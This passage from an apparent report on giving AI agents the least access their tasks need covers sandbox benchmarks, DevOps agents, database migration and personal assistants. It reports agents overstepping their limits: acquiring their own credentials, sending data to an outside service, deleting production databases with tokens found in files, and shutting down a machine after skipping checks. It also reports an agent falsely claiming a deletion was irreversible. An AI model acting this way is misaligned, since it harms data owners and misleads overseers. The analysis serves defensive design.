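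Losing root access caused most of the drop in scores. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 18.0 points in total, 15.3 of them before the study restricted the network or the file system. Across all twelve pairs, the average drop was about 14 points, with about 12 of them lost at the first step, when root was removed.

This result can understate the effect of network limits because the study added the restrictions in a fixed order. A task that had already failed for lack of root couldn't fail again when the network closed. Among the tasks that were still possible under the strictest policy, the network limit broke the benchmark's standard solution to 17, and the limits on files or privileges also broke 11 of those solutions.

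In a disposable container, root access mostly lets an agent install software in the usual places. An operator could probably recover much of the lost usefulness by allowing root there and restricting the network instead. The study did not test that combination, and root does give an agent more ways to attack the container.

### Tasks made harder and tasks made impossible

Since a failure under a restriction doesn't prove that the task needed the missing access, the researchers looked for a solution to every task that worked under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote a new one that stayed within the limits. The remaining seven were impossible:

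- build-pmars and build-pov-ray require the agent to install a program in a protected system directory, /usr/local/bin.
- build-cython-ext and kv-store-grpc require it to install Python packages for the whole system.
- nginx-request-logging and mailman require it to put configuration files and logs in the protected directories /etc and /var.
- count-dataset-tokens requires a file that is available only from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that was not on the approved list.

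None of these needs is dangerous in itself. Six tasks had to write to a particular place on a machine that would soon be thrown away, and the seventh needed one more website. They were impossible only because the wording of the task conflicted with the policy, and changing either would have made them possible again. (Agents passed the seventh in 13 trials anyway, by writing down the correct answer, which they may have memorised.)

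The pairs lost 14 points of usefulness on average, and about six of those points came from these seven impossible tasks. Roughly one more came from faulty grading, where an agent had built a working program in its own workspace but the test checked only the usual system directory. The other seven points, roughly half the loss, came from tasks that the agents could have completed within the limits but for which they failed to find or finish a permitted route.

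That half of the loss was concentrated in the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. An organisation with known solutions to some typical jobs could therefore replay those solutions under a proposed policy to see where agents are likely to struggle, without running an agent.

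Finding a permitted route could take ingenuity. The mcmc-sampling-stan task needed a statistics package whose usual sources were blocked. The agents eventually found a copy in an approved Ubuntu repository, and nearly all of them computed the right answers. But each had installed the package where only its own script could load it, so the task's tests failed in all 36 trials. The researchers' solution added a small script that let any program load the package.

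Agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% on the 82 possible tasks, and most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under both the open and the strictest policies. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling tools from source. Its success rate stayed the same on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

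This persistence is useful when any method that still works is acceptable, as it was here. In other settings, it may lead an agent to get around a limit that its operator meant to be final. The benchmark can't distinguish persistence within limits from a tendency to get around them. One run made 171 blocked network requests, but package installers often retry automatically, so the count is weak evidence of what the model was trying to do.

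The results have other limits. Each score depends on the harness as well as the model. Under the open policy, Luna passed 71.9% of trials with OpenAI's Codex but 34.5% with xAI's Grok Build. The agents might also have done better if someone had told them the rules, as an employer easily could. All four researchers work for Accomplish AI, the company that paid for the experiments. They measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, but not how much they improved security. The 89 benchmark tasks are also not a sample of real work. Every task takes place inside a disposable container, so the study can't show how much access an agent needs to change a system that people are using.

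## DevOps and incident response

A coding agent in a disposable container can damage little except its own copy of the work, but an agent that keeps a live service running has to read, and sometimes change, systems that customers are using. Keeping a service running is part of DevOps, in which the same teams build and run software. When something breaks, an alarm alerts the person on call, who has to find and repair the fault.

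Microsoft and Amazon now both sell agents for DevOps and incident response. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents should respond to every alarm first and call a person only when they are stuck. Tane has started a company based on this proposal. Hochstein compares it to automating a control system, since operations work consists of taking actions to keep a system healthy.

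### What each step needs

The steps of this work need very different permissions. A reasonable minimum for each, and the worst an agent could do with it, would be:

| Step | Least access | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and metrics | Read one application's monitoring data | Leak of anything sensitive in the logs |
| Diagnosis across services | Read the settings, logs and metrics of the application and everything it depends on | Leak of sensitive data from many systems |
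| Restarting or scaling | Restart one service or change how many copies of it run | Outage of that service, or a large bill |
| Deploying | Release a new version of one service | Faulty or malicious code reaches users |
| Changing infrastructure definitions | Update the resources that one definition covers | Loss of servers, networks or databases |
| Changing access rights | Assign one role on one resource | New powers for the agent or an outsider |

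Even seemingly mild permissions, such as restarting and scaling, can let an agent take a service offline. Restarting a service requires the ability to stop it, and an agent that can raise the number of copies from five to ten can usually lower it to zero unless a separate check prevents it.

An agent can contribute to a deployment without write access to production by opening a pull request, which an existing pipeline releases after a person approves it. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that the team running the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, increasingly has its agent draft repairs this way.

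Infrastructure definitions are files that list the servers, networks and databases a system should have. A tool changes the real system to match, so removing a few lines from a file can delete a database. The damage a bad edit can do depends on how much of the system a single file covers.

Changing access rights is the most dangerous step, because an agent that can assign roles freely could give itself every other permission in the table. Cloud companies therefore keep this power separate. For example, Azure's Contributor role gives full access to manage resources but doesn't allow its holder to assign roles, according to an Azure description quoted by the data software company Matillion. Microsoft requires the person who connects its operations agent to a customer's resources to be able to assign roles, but the agent doesn't need that power. But some outages happen because a service has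 lost a permission, and an agent that can't change access rights may find such a fault but can't repair it.

### Why diagnosis needs wide reading

When an alarm goes off, nobody yet knows where the fault is. On Somarouthu's team, a dip in availability might come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm. The evidence for each is in different logs and a different account, and the result of one query determines the next.

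In one case, an alarm suggested that a new AI model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to a record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. It then checked whether the groups had uneven quotas, which exposed a bug in another system that the service relied on. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done the same, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts. As with a search for a bug in code, nobody could have known in advance which few records the agent would need.

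Reads make up 96.9% of this agent's tool calls, and its access to the AWS accounts is read-only. Although the percentage describes the work well, it is a poor measure of its risk, because a single write can do more damage than thousands of reads.

AWS similarly advises customers of its AWS DevOps Agent to let the agent read everything an application depends on, including networks, databases, servers, logs and the access settings that show who can do what. If customers restrict the agent too narrowly, it may miss faults that begin in systems it can't read. AWS also recommends excluding services the application doesn't use and not granting permission to change or delete anything.

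The range of data that DevOps Agent can read has kept growing. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, traces nine versions of the agent's standard policy between March and July. The additions included individual log entries, security findings, lists of user accounts and the catalogue that describes a customer's stored data. Customers can also choose to let the agent read and decrypt files and database entries. This gives the agent access to business data as well as the condition of the machines, so a leak would be much more serious.

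Agents sometimes need write permission just to read data. Takayama asked the agent to count the events in a table of audit logs. AWS's query service scanned about 6.25 gigabytes, but the query failed because the agent lacked permission to write to the storage folder where the service saves its results. A strictly read-only rule would therefore block some ordinary investigations, though permission to write to that one folder would fix this.

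An agent that only investigates can still be very useful. AWS reports that during the preview of DevOps Agent, before it could change customers' systems, customers and partners saw repair times fall by up to 75% and root causes identified with 94% accuracy. These are the vendor's own figures, and even if they are accurate, about one diagnosis in seventeen was wrong.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds that Claude is superb at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with causation, and can therefore misdiagnose an incident. A wrong diagnosis from a read-only agent wastes an engineer's time, but an agent that also makes repairs might act on it and restart a healthy database during an outage.

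### Why repair needs narrow but powerful writing

Once someone has found the fault, the repair may be a single operation on a single resource. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested this on a demonstration system with a broken network connection. AWS's agent worked out that the network needed one new route (an entry that directs traffic) and added it after Takayama approved.

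Nobody knows in advance which operation a repair will need. In June 2026, the first version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allowed ten named actions, including resizing a group of servers, updating a service and modifying a database. It did not allow adding a route. The August version allows almost every action on every resource, except in nine services that mostly deal with identity, accounts and access.

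AWS treats this broad policy as an upper limit. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials for only that operation on those resources. The operation must also be on AWS's list of supported actions. Even with approval, the agent will not delete resources, change permissions boundaries or pass a role to another service. Passing a role could let the agent act through that service with permissions the agent chose.

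These limits blocked another repair that Takayama tried after removing the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule, but AWS's list did not include that operation. Leaving it out is defensible because the same operation can expose a database to the whole internet, but the agent then can't repair a fairly ordinary fault.

Even a very narrow repair permission can be enough to cause an outage. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Its reason was that agents can now do work that once needed a person or even a team, so going without them is a bigger loss than before. The company considers the risk worth taking as long as the products can be made safe, and sees the engineering problem as limiting the possible damage.

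That argument is strongest for work such as restarting services, where the permissions an agent needs also let it cause an outage. It doesn't justify giving the same access to an agent that only investigates. Anthropic itself notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production.

### The levels and modes of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft turns these differences into settings in Azure SRE Agent, a tool for its Azure cloud platform. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running. Each agent has its own identity, which starts with no access. The customer then chooses which resource groups (collections of related resources) the agent may work on.

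Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels. At the default Reader level, the agent can view the resources, logs and metrics in its groups. The Privileged level adds "contributor" roles for the types of resource the agent finds there, so it can restart containers or scale a service.

Even at the Reader level, an agent has one kind of write access. Microsoft gives every agent a role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, which may contain many resource groups. The agent needs to close alerts it has dealt with, but it could misjudge one and close it while the fault continues. It could also interfere with monitoring for systems outside its assigned groups.

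The Privileged level is broad in a different way, because it grants roles by resource type regardless of which repair the customer has in mind. Customers can remove whole resource groups from it, but not individual permissions. A customer who wants an agent that can restart a single service would do better to start with Reader and add a narrower role.

A Reader agent can also perform an operation beyond its own permissions by using an administrator's credentials. If a user asks it to scale an application, for example, it first asks an administrator for permission. Microsoft says the agent doesn't retain the credentials after the operation. This keeps its standing access small, but the most it can do depends on what the administrator can do and is willing to approve.

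A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks before using permissions it already has. In Review mode, according to Microsoft, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems and routine reports. The company also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it act on any of them without approval.

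The defaults don't fully match this advice. The agent's overall mode starts as Review, but each new incident response plan starts as Autonomous. A customer who chose Privileged and left a new plan unchanged could therefore have an agent that changes production systems without asking for approval.

Review mode also doesn't require approval for sending emails, posting to Microsoft Teams or querying outside data sources. Customers who want checks on those actions have to add them separately.

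In August 2026, the Microsoft engineers who build the agent described a simpler rule for production, under which the agent can read freely, needs a person's approval to write, and cannot delete. They consider this safe but crude, because restarting a disposable test machine needs the same approval as shutting down a critical one. They are building a separate guard that would judge each action by its operation, its target and the evidence behind it.

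The rule fits the distinction between diagnosis and repair, but it is meant to prevent damage to systems rather than leaks. An agent with free read access can still see secrets, and what it does with them may not count as a change to production.

### Four failures in Azure SRE Agent

The engineers also described four failures, none involving an attacker, that led them to redesign the agent. They did not say how often such failures occurred, so the cases are best read as examples of what can go wrong.

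During an early test, the agent was creating a pull request when its GitHub token expired. It started a new login, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the resulting credentials for later use. To do this, it used its access to GitHub and its own disk, and its permission to read the software that controlled it. The task needed access to GitHub, but not to the control software. If the agent had been unable to access that software, and the software had renewed the token itself, the agent could have finished the pull request without acquiring its own credentials. Microsoft has since separated the agent from the control software, and the agent's sandbox can now use credentials without holding them.

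In another failure, the agent received an alert with a screenshot attached. It had no tool for interpreting images, so it used its open outgoing network access to send the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. This was only a test image, but the agent could have sent a customer's data to the same unvetted company. Blocking unknown addresses would have prevented that, but the agent still couldn't have read the screenshot. An approved image tool would have let it do the task with much less access.

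In a third case, an agent investigating a problem found a credential in a customer's code repository. It copied the credential into its report and into its memory, with a note to itself not to use it. To do this, it used its permissions to read the repository and to write reports and memories. The credential now existed in two more places that no one would think to check when replacing old credentials.

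Narrower access would have helped less here. The agent needed to read the repository to investigate, and nobody had told its operators that the repository contained a secret. Removing the agent's memory would have prevented one copy of the secret, but it would also have stopped the agent from learning from past incidents. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before it reaches the model. This leaves the agent's access to the code intact but depends on the filter recognising each secret.

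In the most serious case, the agent shut down a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware, after making only three of the five required safety checks. The logging service had stopped working after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead.

The agent used a permission its task required, the power to shut down machines. Limiting that permission to a list of machines would have reduced the possible damage but would not have protected the machines on the list. The approval rule could have stopped the action, but it did not cover the route the agent used. The engineers recently closed a similar gap that let an agent perform a blocked action through a different tool.

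A better restriction would have withheld the permission until all five checks had succeeded. The agent could then have done its job on an ordinary day, but would have had to stop when the logs were unavailable. An ordinary role can't do this, because it specifies which machines the agent may shut down but not what must happen first. A program outside the agent would have to verify the checks and then grant the permission. Without one, containment depends on the model stopping when it lacks evidence, which it failed to do in this case.

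### The Kiro outage at Amazon

The best-documented outage linked to an agent with production access happened at AWS in December 2025. In February 2026, Reuters summarised a Financial Times report that Amazon's engineers had allowed the agent, Kiro, to make certain changes to a system used by customers. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places the outage in one of AWS's regions in mainland China.

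Amazon confirmed the interruption but blamed user error, a misconfigured role, rather than AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The company argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. This is a fair point about the role's permissions, which would have allowed anyone using the role to delete the environment, but an engineer with the same permissions might not have chosen to do so. A misconfigured role and a bad decision by the agent could both have contributed, as an unguarded booking system and an agent's choice did in the gym case that CoSAI described.

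The approval step may also have failed. In TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, an AWS spokesperson says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. If so, someone either changed that default or approved the action that caused the outage. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a human engineer's production changes would normally have needed a colleague's approval, but Kiro's did not.

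Whether a narrower role would have been enough depends on the task, which the public accounts don't specify. If it was a small repair, a role that could update the environment but not delete it would probably have allowed the work and prevented the outage. If the environment needed rebuilding, Kiro could have created and tested the new one alongside the old. It would then have needed permission to delete only once the old environment was no longer in use.

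## Data migration

During a data migration, engineers normally keep the old system until the new one works. This precaution was missing in the Kiro outage. Suppose a company asks an agent to move an online shop's database from its own server to one that Amazon manages. Both servers run PostgreSQL, an open-source database, and AWS Database Migration Service (DMS) copies the data.

The agent first inventories the tables. DMS then copies the existing rows in bulk and, because customers are still placing orders, keeps copying each change as it happens. The agent reshapes the data where the new system needs a different form and checks the result against the original. At cutover, the company switches the shop to the new database, and it later deletes the old one.

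### What each phase needs

These are roughly the minimum privileges each phase needs. In PostgreSQL, SELECT is the right to read a table and TRUNCATE is the right to empty one. The privileges needed at cutover depend on how the shop locates its database.

| Phase | On the old database | On the new database | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Connect and read the list of tables, columns and keys | None | Leak of the database's structure |
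| Bulk copy | SELECT on every table copied | Create tables; SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and TRUNCATE on them | Leak of every row |
| Continuous replication | Replication right and SELECT; table ownership to set it up | Right to create a subscription, then to write the changes | Leak of every row and later change; a full disk on the old server |
| Transformation | None | Ownership of the tables to reshape | Corruption of the new copy |
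| Validation | SELECT on every table compared | SELECT on the same tables; write to one table of errors | Leak of every row; a false report of success |
| Cutover | Stop the shop from writing | Let the shop write; change the address it uses | Outage or lost orders |
| Deletion | Ownership of the data, or the right to delete the server | None | Permanent loss of anything the copy missed |

The bulk copy has to read everything, so no token or role can narrow its access. According to AWS's *Using a PostgreSQL database as a source for homogeneous data migrations*, a one-time copy needs only SELECT on the tables. That permission is still enough to leak every customer's address. Withholding a sensitive column doesn't work well either. AWS warns that DMS needs to read all of a table's columns and that tasks fail when permissions are missing.

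On the new database, the script in AWS's *Step 3* lets the migration account change, delete or empty every table in the schema (a named group of tables). While the new database is only a copy, misuse of these privileges would at worst force the company to restart the migration. After cutover, the same privileges would let the account empty the live shop's tables, so the company has to revoke them before or during cutover.

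The documentation encourages over-privilege most for continuous replication. If the customer runs the database, AWS tells them to make the DMS account a superuser, which bypasses almost every permission check. If Amazon manages the database, AWS requires both the nearest equivalent, rds_superuser, and a narrower role called rds_replication. But in the documentation for its China regions, AWS states that the account doesn't need rds_superuser. Microsoft doesn't require it either in its instructions for connecting a different replication product to Amazon's databases.

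PostgreSQL's *Security* gives a smaller set of minimum permissions for the database's built-in replication. The account that copies the data needs the replication right and SELECT, while the owner of the tables can set up their publication separately. Some of the extra permissions for DMS are also needed only for setup. A superuser has to create the trigger that DMS can use to record changes to table structure, but an ordinary account can then do the copying. Customers who don't need the trigger can turn it off.

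Even the narrower account needs monitoring. PostgreSQL checks the account's privileges on the old database only when the connection starts, so revoking SELECT during a copy doesn't stop it. The old server also keeps its log of changes until the copying program has read them, so an account that can't alter orders could still fill the disk and take the shop offline. AWS recommends an alarm in case the log takes up too much space.

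### Separating the duties

A migration doesn't need a single account that can read all the old data, write to the new database and delete the old one. DMS connects to each database separately, so one account can have read-only access to customers' records on the old server, and another can write to the new database without any access to the old server. DMS uses both accounts at once, but the agent needs neither password. An administrator could set up the two connections and let the agent start, stop and monitor the copy.

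The agent should not also be able to choose the destination. If it could define a new connection, it could have DMS send the whole database to an outsider's server.

AWS's *Create application users and roles in Aurora PostgreSQL-Compatible* follows a similar principle for everyday work, with different accounts for reading, writing, deploying and administering. A migration can also separate permissions by time. During the copy, nobody needs permission to delete the old database, and a person can run that command weeks later.

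### Databases that agents have deleted

In several well-known cases, an agent deleted live data with access that its task didn't need:

| Case | Access the agent had | What the task needed | What the owner recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | One database shared by the test and live versions of an app | A development database | The deleted data |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The cloud infrastructure of a live course platform | Resources for a separate website | The full database, after 24 hours |
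| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the owner's whole hosting account | A test environment | At first a three-month-old backup, later all the data |
| A personal website, July 2026 | A live database, with no restricted role | The database's structure and a disposable test database | Most of the data |

The first case involved Replit, a service on which people build apps by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using Replit's agent to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a database containing 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction in capitals eleven times. The agent then falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible, although, as The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide described how to roll back a database.

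Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" (SFist, 2025), and the company separated the test and live databases.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on Alexey Grigorev's blog, alexeyondata, describes the best-documented case of 2026. Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club courses, was using Claude Code to move a website from another hosting service to AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he wanted to add the site to the infrastructure definitions of his live course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he declined.

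Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list, called a state file, of those it manages. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing platform and started building a second one. Grigorev interrupted it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file, and Claude unpacked it into its working folder, so Terraform's list now described the live platform. Claude then suggested deleting everything on the list with one command. Grigorev hadn't noticed the change of file and let the command run.

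The command destroyed the database and its automated snapshots (copies of a database at one moment). The database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had told Claude not to touch production and had turned off its permission checks. He blames himself for the deletion and thinks the agent should not have been able to reach the live database. A separate AWS account for the new website would have let Claude do the whole job without that access.

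*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A Claude model running in Cursor, a coding tool, met a credential problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Crane, the company's founder, had created the token to manage web addresses and hadn't known it could delete anything.

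Crane also claims that the hosting company, Railway, offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens were available, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered all the data from backups it kept elsewhere.

The case closest to ordinary migration work dates from July 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 was repairing the structure of a website's database with a tool called Prisma. Older versions of Prisma plan a change by replaying past migrations in a disposable "shadow" database, which they first wipe without a confirmation prompt. Claude gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. Claude was only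 comparing two versions of the structure, which doesn't require permission to change live data. With a read-only account, the command would have failed harmlessly.

### Writing the migration without running it

The main alternative is for the agent to write a migration program that an automated pipeline runs with credentials the agent never has. The agent works with the database's structure and tests the program on either masked data (real rows with the sensitive values replaced) or synthetic (invented) data. A person then reviews the program before the pipeline runs it.

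Replit now does something similar for changes to a database's structure. Its agent can change only the development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit shows which changes could remove data and applies them to the live database after the user approves. In most apps, the agent can still read live data through a read-only copy, so this protects the data from damage more than from leaks.

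Prisma plans to keep production database credentials away from agents. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a planned service that would test a migration on a duplicate of the live database, back up the original and then run the migration. The agent would have only a token for requesting the migration. Madden, who writes for Prisma, argues that these deletions are failures of tools more than of agents. The shadow database supports that view, as do error messages in older tools that named the option for overriding a warning. But the argument fits PocketOS less well, because that agent went looking for a credential and chose to delete something nobody had asked it to delete.

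A pipeline would have prevented all four deletions if it had been the agent's only route to the live system. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a company whose pipeline could run only two safe migration commands. But an agent working outside the pipeline got the live database's credentials from a settings file, and a Prisma command then wiped the database.

Keeping the agent away from real rows also limits prompt injection. A customer could put hidden instructions in a delivery note, but an agent that sees only synthetic notes would never read them.

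The pipeline doesn't protect the data from mistakes in the program. Suppose the shop's old system recorded some prices in pounds and others in pence, and the agent assumes they are all in pounds. The agent can't access the live data directly, but the pipeline would apply that mistake to every order, using credentials that allow it to change them all.

Automatic checks can stop some bad programs. The latest version of Prisma won't run a migration on a database that isn't in the expected state, and it labels any step that destroys structure or data as destructive. It also checks the result of each step. In Madden's example, a step adds a column for phone numbers, and the check confirms that the column exists. But a later step that put the wrong phone number in every row could pass a similar check.

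Safety then depends on tests and review, which is still better than watching an agent work. A reviewer can spend a day on a program that doesn't change, and the company can do as many trial runs as it likes. Grigorev, by contrast, had to judge a command in the middle of a session, after its effect had changed without his noticing.

### Where test data falls short

Synthetic data follows the rules the agent knows about, but old databases often contain rows that break them. Replit lists several changes that can fail on existing data. Converting a text column to numbers fails if someone typed "about 20". Requiring unique email addresses fails if two customers share one. Adding a required field with no default value fails if the table already has rows.

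Masked data is closer to the real data but can hide the same problems. If the masking program gives every customer a new email address, the duplicates disappear. If it replaces every name with an unaccented English one, the test won't reveal that the two databases store accented letters differently. AWS advises customers to check for such differences when rows fail to match.

The best test is therefore to run the program on a full copy of the live data. The pipeline can do this somewhere the agent can't reach and return only counts and error messages. The error messages can still leak a little data. For example, PostgreSQL's standard error for a duplicate email address includes the address. The company could remove such values first, but the agent would then have less information for fixing the fault.

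### Cutover and deletion

However much the company tests the migration, it must eventually switch the shop to the new database. Anyone who can make the switch can make it too early, before the last orders have arrived there. The company can limit the agent to choosing between the old and new database addresses, but that is still a powerful permission.

The old database is the best protection at this stage. If the shop starts failing within minutes, the company can switch back and re-enter the few orders placed since. After a week, switching back would mean losing a week's orders or merging them by hand. A snapshot taken just before cutover has the same problem, because it also lacks the later orders. Copying new orders to the old database would keep it current, but would require permission to write there and could copy mistakes too.

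Deleting the old database removes the fallback, so a snapshot matters more at this stage. The snapshot has to survive the deletion, which Grigorev's automated snapshots did not. He now also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. The company could go further and store the final snapshot in an account that the person or agent deleting the database can't access.

The company can also delay deleting the old database until it has blocked all connections and seen whether anything breaks, though this uses some storage. Hosting companies have added their own delays. Replit lets customers recover a removed production database for seven days, and Railway now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours.

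Those delays help when someone notices the loss quickly, as the owners did in all four cases. But a migration can damage data while the shop seems to work normally. AWS notes that DMS doesn't copy default values or most of the rules that keep data consistent, so someone has to recreate them. If the agent leaves out one of those rules, the new database may accept orders for customers who don't exist. The company might not notice that old prices were converted wrongly until it prepares its annual accounts.

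By then the snapshots may have expired. Replit's *Data recovery*, for example, gives Core plan customers seven days of history to restore from. Even a surviving snapshot would be hard to use, because restoring it would erase months of valid orders. Someone would have to find the original prices and correct only the affected rows, without overwriting staff's later deliberate changes.

DMS can compare the old and new databases row by row before cutover, but AWS says this works only for tables with a primary key (a value that identifies each row) or another unique index. DMS also can't normally apply later updates to tables without a primary key, so some of the tables most likely to fall out of date are ones it can't check. Where the migration deliberately changes values, a simple comparison reports differences even if the changes are correct. The checker therefore needs a separate statement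 of how the values should change, preferably from someone other than the agent that wrote the migration program, because that agent could repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

The shop could check the migration by comparing each month's total sales with the figures already in its accounts. It could also keep a read-only archive of the old database, along with the exact program that converted it, until after the next annual accounts. But the archive would contain every customer's personal data, and privacy law may require the shop to delete some of it sooner.

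## Personal assistance

A personal assistant's permissions are harder to plan than a migration's, because engineers know the phases of a migration in advance, while an assistant's user may ask for any errand. The assistant also works in accounts that hold years of mail, appointments and files. The best-known assistant of this kind is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it can work across local files, shell commands, email, calendars and web services, and needs the user's credentials to do so. It can also extend itself by installing other people's add-ons or changing its own code. By May 2026, five months after the project began, it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub.

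### What each errand needs

The table shows roughly the narrowest practical access for common errands. The first six rows use Google's current scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The last three cover businesses and websites that usually don't publish a list of permissions.

| Errand | Narrowest practical access | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting what to archive or delete | gmail.readonly | Reading every message |
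| Labelling, archiving or binning mail | gmail.modify | Reading every message and sending mail as the user |
| Finding a free time | calendar.events.freebusy | Seeing when the user is busy on any day |
| Adding an appointment | calendar.app.created | Inviting outsiders to events |
| Moving an appointment | calendar.events.owned | Changing or deleting any event on the user's own calendars |
| Filing online documents | drive.file, for files the user picks | Changing or deleting those files |
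| Booking | The user's account with one business | Changing or cancelling other bookings |
| Buying | An account at one shop and a card with a low limit | Unwanted purchases up to the limit |
| Acting in a browser | A separate browser profile, logged in to one site | Anything the user can do on that site |

An agent that labels messages, archives them or moves them to the trash needs Google's gmail.modify scope, which also lets it write and send email to anyone as the user. Google has a separate scope for labels, but it only covers editing the user's set of labels, not applying them to messages. The gmail.compose scope also covers both drafting and sending. Gmail's scopes therefore can't limit an assistant to drafting replies without sending them, so the software between the agent and Gmail has to enforce that restriction.

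Gmail's broadest permission scope adds the power to delete messages permanently without putting them in the trash first. Google tells developers to request it only if they need that power, but also requires it for any program that uses IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail. An assistant that connects through IMAP can therefore permanently delete messages even if it only needs to read them.

An agent could also sort new mail by writing filters, the rules that Gmail applies to messages as they arrive. It would need one scope for changing settings and another for seeing senders and subject lines. It couldn't send mail or read the body of a message, but a bad filter could move everything from the user's bank to the trash. Neither this pair of scopes nor gmail.modify includes the other, so this is another case of incomparable grants. Xu found that as many as seven of Gmail's 14 scopes are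 mutually incomparable.

Calendar access can be divided more finely. With Google's free/busy scope, an agent can see when the user is busy but not why. Cronofy, which sells scheduling software, has a mode that requests only this scope, the list of the user's calendars and basic identity details, so a commercial product can work with that little access. An agent that needs to add appointments can be limited to changing events on a calendar it creates, so it can't move a dentist's appointment on the user's main calendar. It may still be able to send information to an outsider by adding them as a guest to an event and putting the information in the description.

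Google's drive.file scope covers only files that the app created or the user chose for it. That is enough for an agent to file one contract, but a user who wants it to sort 2,000 scans would probably rather grant access to the whole Drive than choose each file.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) shows that an agent in a logged-in browser can even approve someone else's access to the user's account. A separate browser profile at least limits this risk to one site.

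### Why assistants end up with more

Apps sometimes request more access than they need because of how services divide up data. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and judged that 50 requested too much access. These were conventional apps, and the researchers inferred their needs from descriptions of what they did. In some cases the developers had no narrower option. A travel feature that extracts itineraries from flight confirmations must request access to all the user's mail, because Gmail has no scope for messages from airlines.

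This problem is worse for an assistant because, as with finding a bug, it may not be clear beforehand where to look. If the user asks when a guest's train arrives, the answer could be in an email, a calendar entry or an attached ticket.

Assistants may also need access at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues found that most apps need data only during installation, when the user does something, or on a schedule. Fewer than 3% needed it whenever someone other than the user acted. An assistant that answers mail while its user sleeps needs this kind of access, and it has to keep that access even when nobody is supervising it.

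The range of errands also broadens the permissions that users give a personal assistant. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, notes that OpenClaw's website offers to clear inboxes, send emails, manage calendars and check users in for flights. A careful user could change the permissions for each errand, but most people would presumably rather connect everything once, because convenience is the reason for having an assistant.

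Websites also rarely let a customer give an agent access to only part of an account. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a prototype site that allows this. The user decides which personal details each agent may see, and the site checks the agent's session key before releasing them. In one test, an agent with a low trust rating requested the user's email address and phone number and received only the email address. The site also ended each session automatically after a set time. An ordinary shop would have to build these controls itself, but its customers can already give an agent their password.

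### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

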